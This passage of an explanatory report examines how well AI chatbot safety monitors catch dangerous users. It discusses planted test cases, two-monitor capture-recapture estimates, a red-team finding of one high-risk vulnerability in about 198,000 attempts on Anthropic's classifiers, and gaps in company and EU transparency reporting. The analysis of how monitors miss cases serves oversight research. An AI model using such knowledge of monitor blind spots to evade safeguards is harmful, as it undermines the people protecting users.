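Outsiders can plant cases too, though they can rarely see what the monitor does. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. They then tested the form that EU users can use to report harmful content. Almost none of the reports got a response, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This reflects poorly on the reporting channel but doesn't measure the monitor's recall. OpenAI might have read some reports without replying, and its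 monitor might have flagged the conversations anyway.

Expert testers try to defeat a system before or during its release. Their results show how much work a determined attacker would need, but not what share of real cases the monitor misses. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on its newest classifiers. An attacker who finds a method that works can use it for every later request and share it with others, so this figure is not the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers miss.

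### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can do the same with two monitors. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ serious cases and have $m$ of these in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a second monitor finds 60 of the 100 serious exchanges. If its mistakes are independent of those of the first monitor, which found 43, the two should share about 26 cases. The estimated total is then $43 \times 60 / 26 \approx 99$, close to the true total of 100, although the monitors found only 77 cases between them.

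The estimate is too low when both monitors respond to the same clues. If alarming words raise the number of cases that both monitors flag from 26 to 36, the formula gives a total of 72. The monitors have found 67, so the developer would conclude that about five cases remain when the real number is 33. This error is especially dangerous because the developer becomes more confident as the monitors agree more. Pairing a probe with a separate classifier should reduce the error, though their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

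The formula also uses only confirmed cases. If each monitor wrongly flagged 1% of exchanges, reviewers would have to check nearly 200,000 flags a day to find the real cases.

Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material show how one detector can find what another can't. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) attributes 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026 to hash-matching, which can find only known files, and 2,018 to a classifier that looks for new material. Without the classifier, Anthropic would probably have missed most of those 2,018. The figures show that hash-matching, the older method, missed cases, but they can't be used in the formula because Anthropic doesn't report how many cases both tools found, and the tools look for different files.

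### Working back from attacks

After an attack, a developer can check whether it had flagged the attacker. This is the only method that starts from actual harm, and it can also show which stage failed. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's automated monitor correctly flagged the first account, but the company still missed the case. Better recall on single exchanges might not have helped OpenAI connect the second account with the first.

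Too few attacks are known to estimate a monitor's recall reliably. If a monitor had flagged three of five known attackers, its true recall could plausibly be from about 15% to 95%. Known attacks are also a biased sample, because they exclude the attacks that monitoring helped to stop. Suppose ten people are planning attacks, the monitor flags six of them, and the police stop four of those six. Six people then carry out attacks, and the monitor had flagged two of them. Recall calculated from these attacks would be 33%, although the monitor flagged 60% of the planners.

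Police requests could supply more cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026. Some of these presumably concerned violent crimes. For each of those crimes, OpenAI could check whether its monitor had flagged the account before the police asked, and publish the total without identifying anyone. The sample would still leave out attackers whose use of ChatGPT the police never discovered.

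### When a flagged user does nothing

Outcomes are just as hard to interpret for the people a monitor does flag. A user who never attacks anyone may have been harmless all along, may have stopped because of a police visit or a parent's help, or may still be planning. In the earlier example, police visits halved a 1 in 100 risk for each of 200 users. On average, one of them still attacks and 199 do not, including one who would have attacked without the visit, but nobody can tell which one. The same result would let a critic count 199 false alarms and the company claim any number of prevented attacks.

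Waiting longer helps only a little. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the first account, so anyone following up after six months would have recorded the case as a false alarm.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of referrals would be to compare similar users whom a developer did and didn't refer. Deliberately withholding a referral would be hard to defend, but a developer could compare users whose cases fell just above and just below its referral threshold. However, researchers would need about 4,700 users in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 200. At its current rate of just over 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI would need almost six years to refer that many people.

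What the police find is more useful in the short run. A loaded gun and a map of the school are good evidence of a plan, whether or not an attack would have followed. Finding neither is weaker evidence of innocence, because the police may not have searched the house or may have arrived before the person bought anything.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish regular counts, but they mostly measure what governments asked for and what the companies caught.

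| Count | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests for content, July–December 2025 | 75 | 2 |
| Government requests for other account data, July–December 2025 | 224 | 20 |
| Emergency requests, July–December 2025 | 10 | 0 |
| Child-safety reports, January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 15,079 |
| Company's own referrals over violence | Not in these reports | Not in these reports |
| Estimated missed cases | Not in these reports | Not in these reports |

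The number of government requests can't be used to estimate the number of company referrals, or vice versa, because police initiate the requests and the company initiates the referrals. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. That shows how it responds to outside requests, but not how often it made referrals on its own initiative.

OpenAI's child-safety reports count the reports the company itself makes, but a rise in that count doesn't show whether it is missing fewer cases. The company made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up 69% in a year. It may have caught a larger share of the abuse, or there may have been more abuse to catch, in which case the number of missed cases could have risen too. OpenAI also warns that it may report the same user or file more than once.

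Anthropic's ban and appeal figures don't show how many cases of severe misuse it missed. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the following six months. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so most of them probably have nothing to do with severe harm. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. Appeals can reveal mistaken bans but not missed cases, because users whose misuse went undetected have no ban to appeal.

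OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company plans to explain how it detects, investigates and responds to violence, and to include anonymized examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't promised referral counts by country or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. Anonymized examples would help outsiders judge OpenAI's standard for a referral, especially if they included cases it decided not to refer. Readers couldn't estimate recall from examples of successes alone.

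### The figures outsiders would need

One law requires companies to report on missed cases. The European Commission set out templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) for the reports that online services must publish under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online content. The table compares these templates with the information an outsider would need to judge a chatbot's monitoring.

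| Figure | Why it matters | Do the EU templates require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and accounts monitored | Turns every other count into a rate | Only monthly users, for the largest services |
| Flags, human reviews, bans and referrals | Shows where cases drop out | Restrictions on content and accounts, but not flags or referrals |
| Precision at each stage | Shows how many harmless people each stage affects | For automatic removals |
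| Misses found among unflagged exchanges, with the sampling method | Limits how many cases the monitor could be missing | Recall for automatic removals, with no set sampling method |
| Recall on planted cases, and who wrote them | Tests the whole pipeline | No |
| Results of referrals after a fixed period | Separates confirmed plans from unresolved cases | No |
| Known attackers, flagged and unflagged | Checks the monitor against real harm | No |

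Companies must report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", separately for each type of moderation system. The wording is awkward because recall also depends on the content that a classifier failed to remove. Companies must describe how they calculated the figures, but each can choose how to find missed content.

In their first reports, which cover the second half of 2025, TikTok reported a recall of 94%, Facebook 52%, and YouTube 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. YouTube's classifiers are unlikely to be 600 times worse than TikTok's, so the companies probably disagree about what belongs in the total used to calculate recall. YouTube also reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a precision of 86% for users' content. If all three figures describe the same material, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and a classifier that removed nothing would have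 been just as accurate. Trujillo and colleagues also found that three of the eight platforms broke their figures down by country, although the rules require a breakdown by language, and that Pinterest gave neither.

The templates are a worse fit for chatbots. OpenAI's EU report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, but its cover letter, *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, contains no error rates and refers readers to the completed templates. A year earlier, before the templates applied, OpenAI answered the question about error rates by citing a 42% improvement on an internal test, without giving recall. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and Anthropic says the format "is not always suitable" for such a service. Even a perfectly completed template would omit the flags that matter most for planned violence,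 because those lead to human review instead of automatic removal.

California's SB 53 doesn't fill the gap, since its reporting duties concern catastrophic risk. European regulators will gain stronger powers over ChatGPT in January 2027. The European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, which adds that vetted researchers will be able to request data on some risks. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* lists duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo an independent audit every year, and give regulators data on demand. None of these duties expressly requires OpenAI to estimate how many dangerous users it misses. But if regulators treat planned violence as one of ChatGPT's systemic risks, they could ask for the results of planted tests and a sample of exchanges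 that scored just below the alarm threshold.
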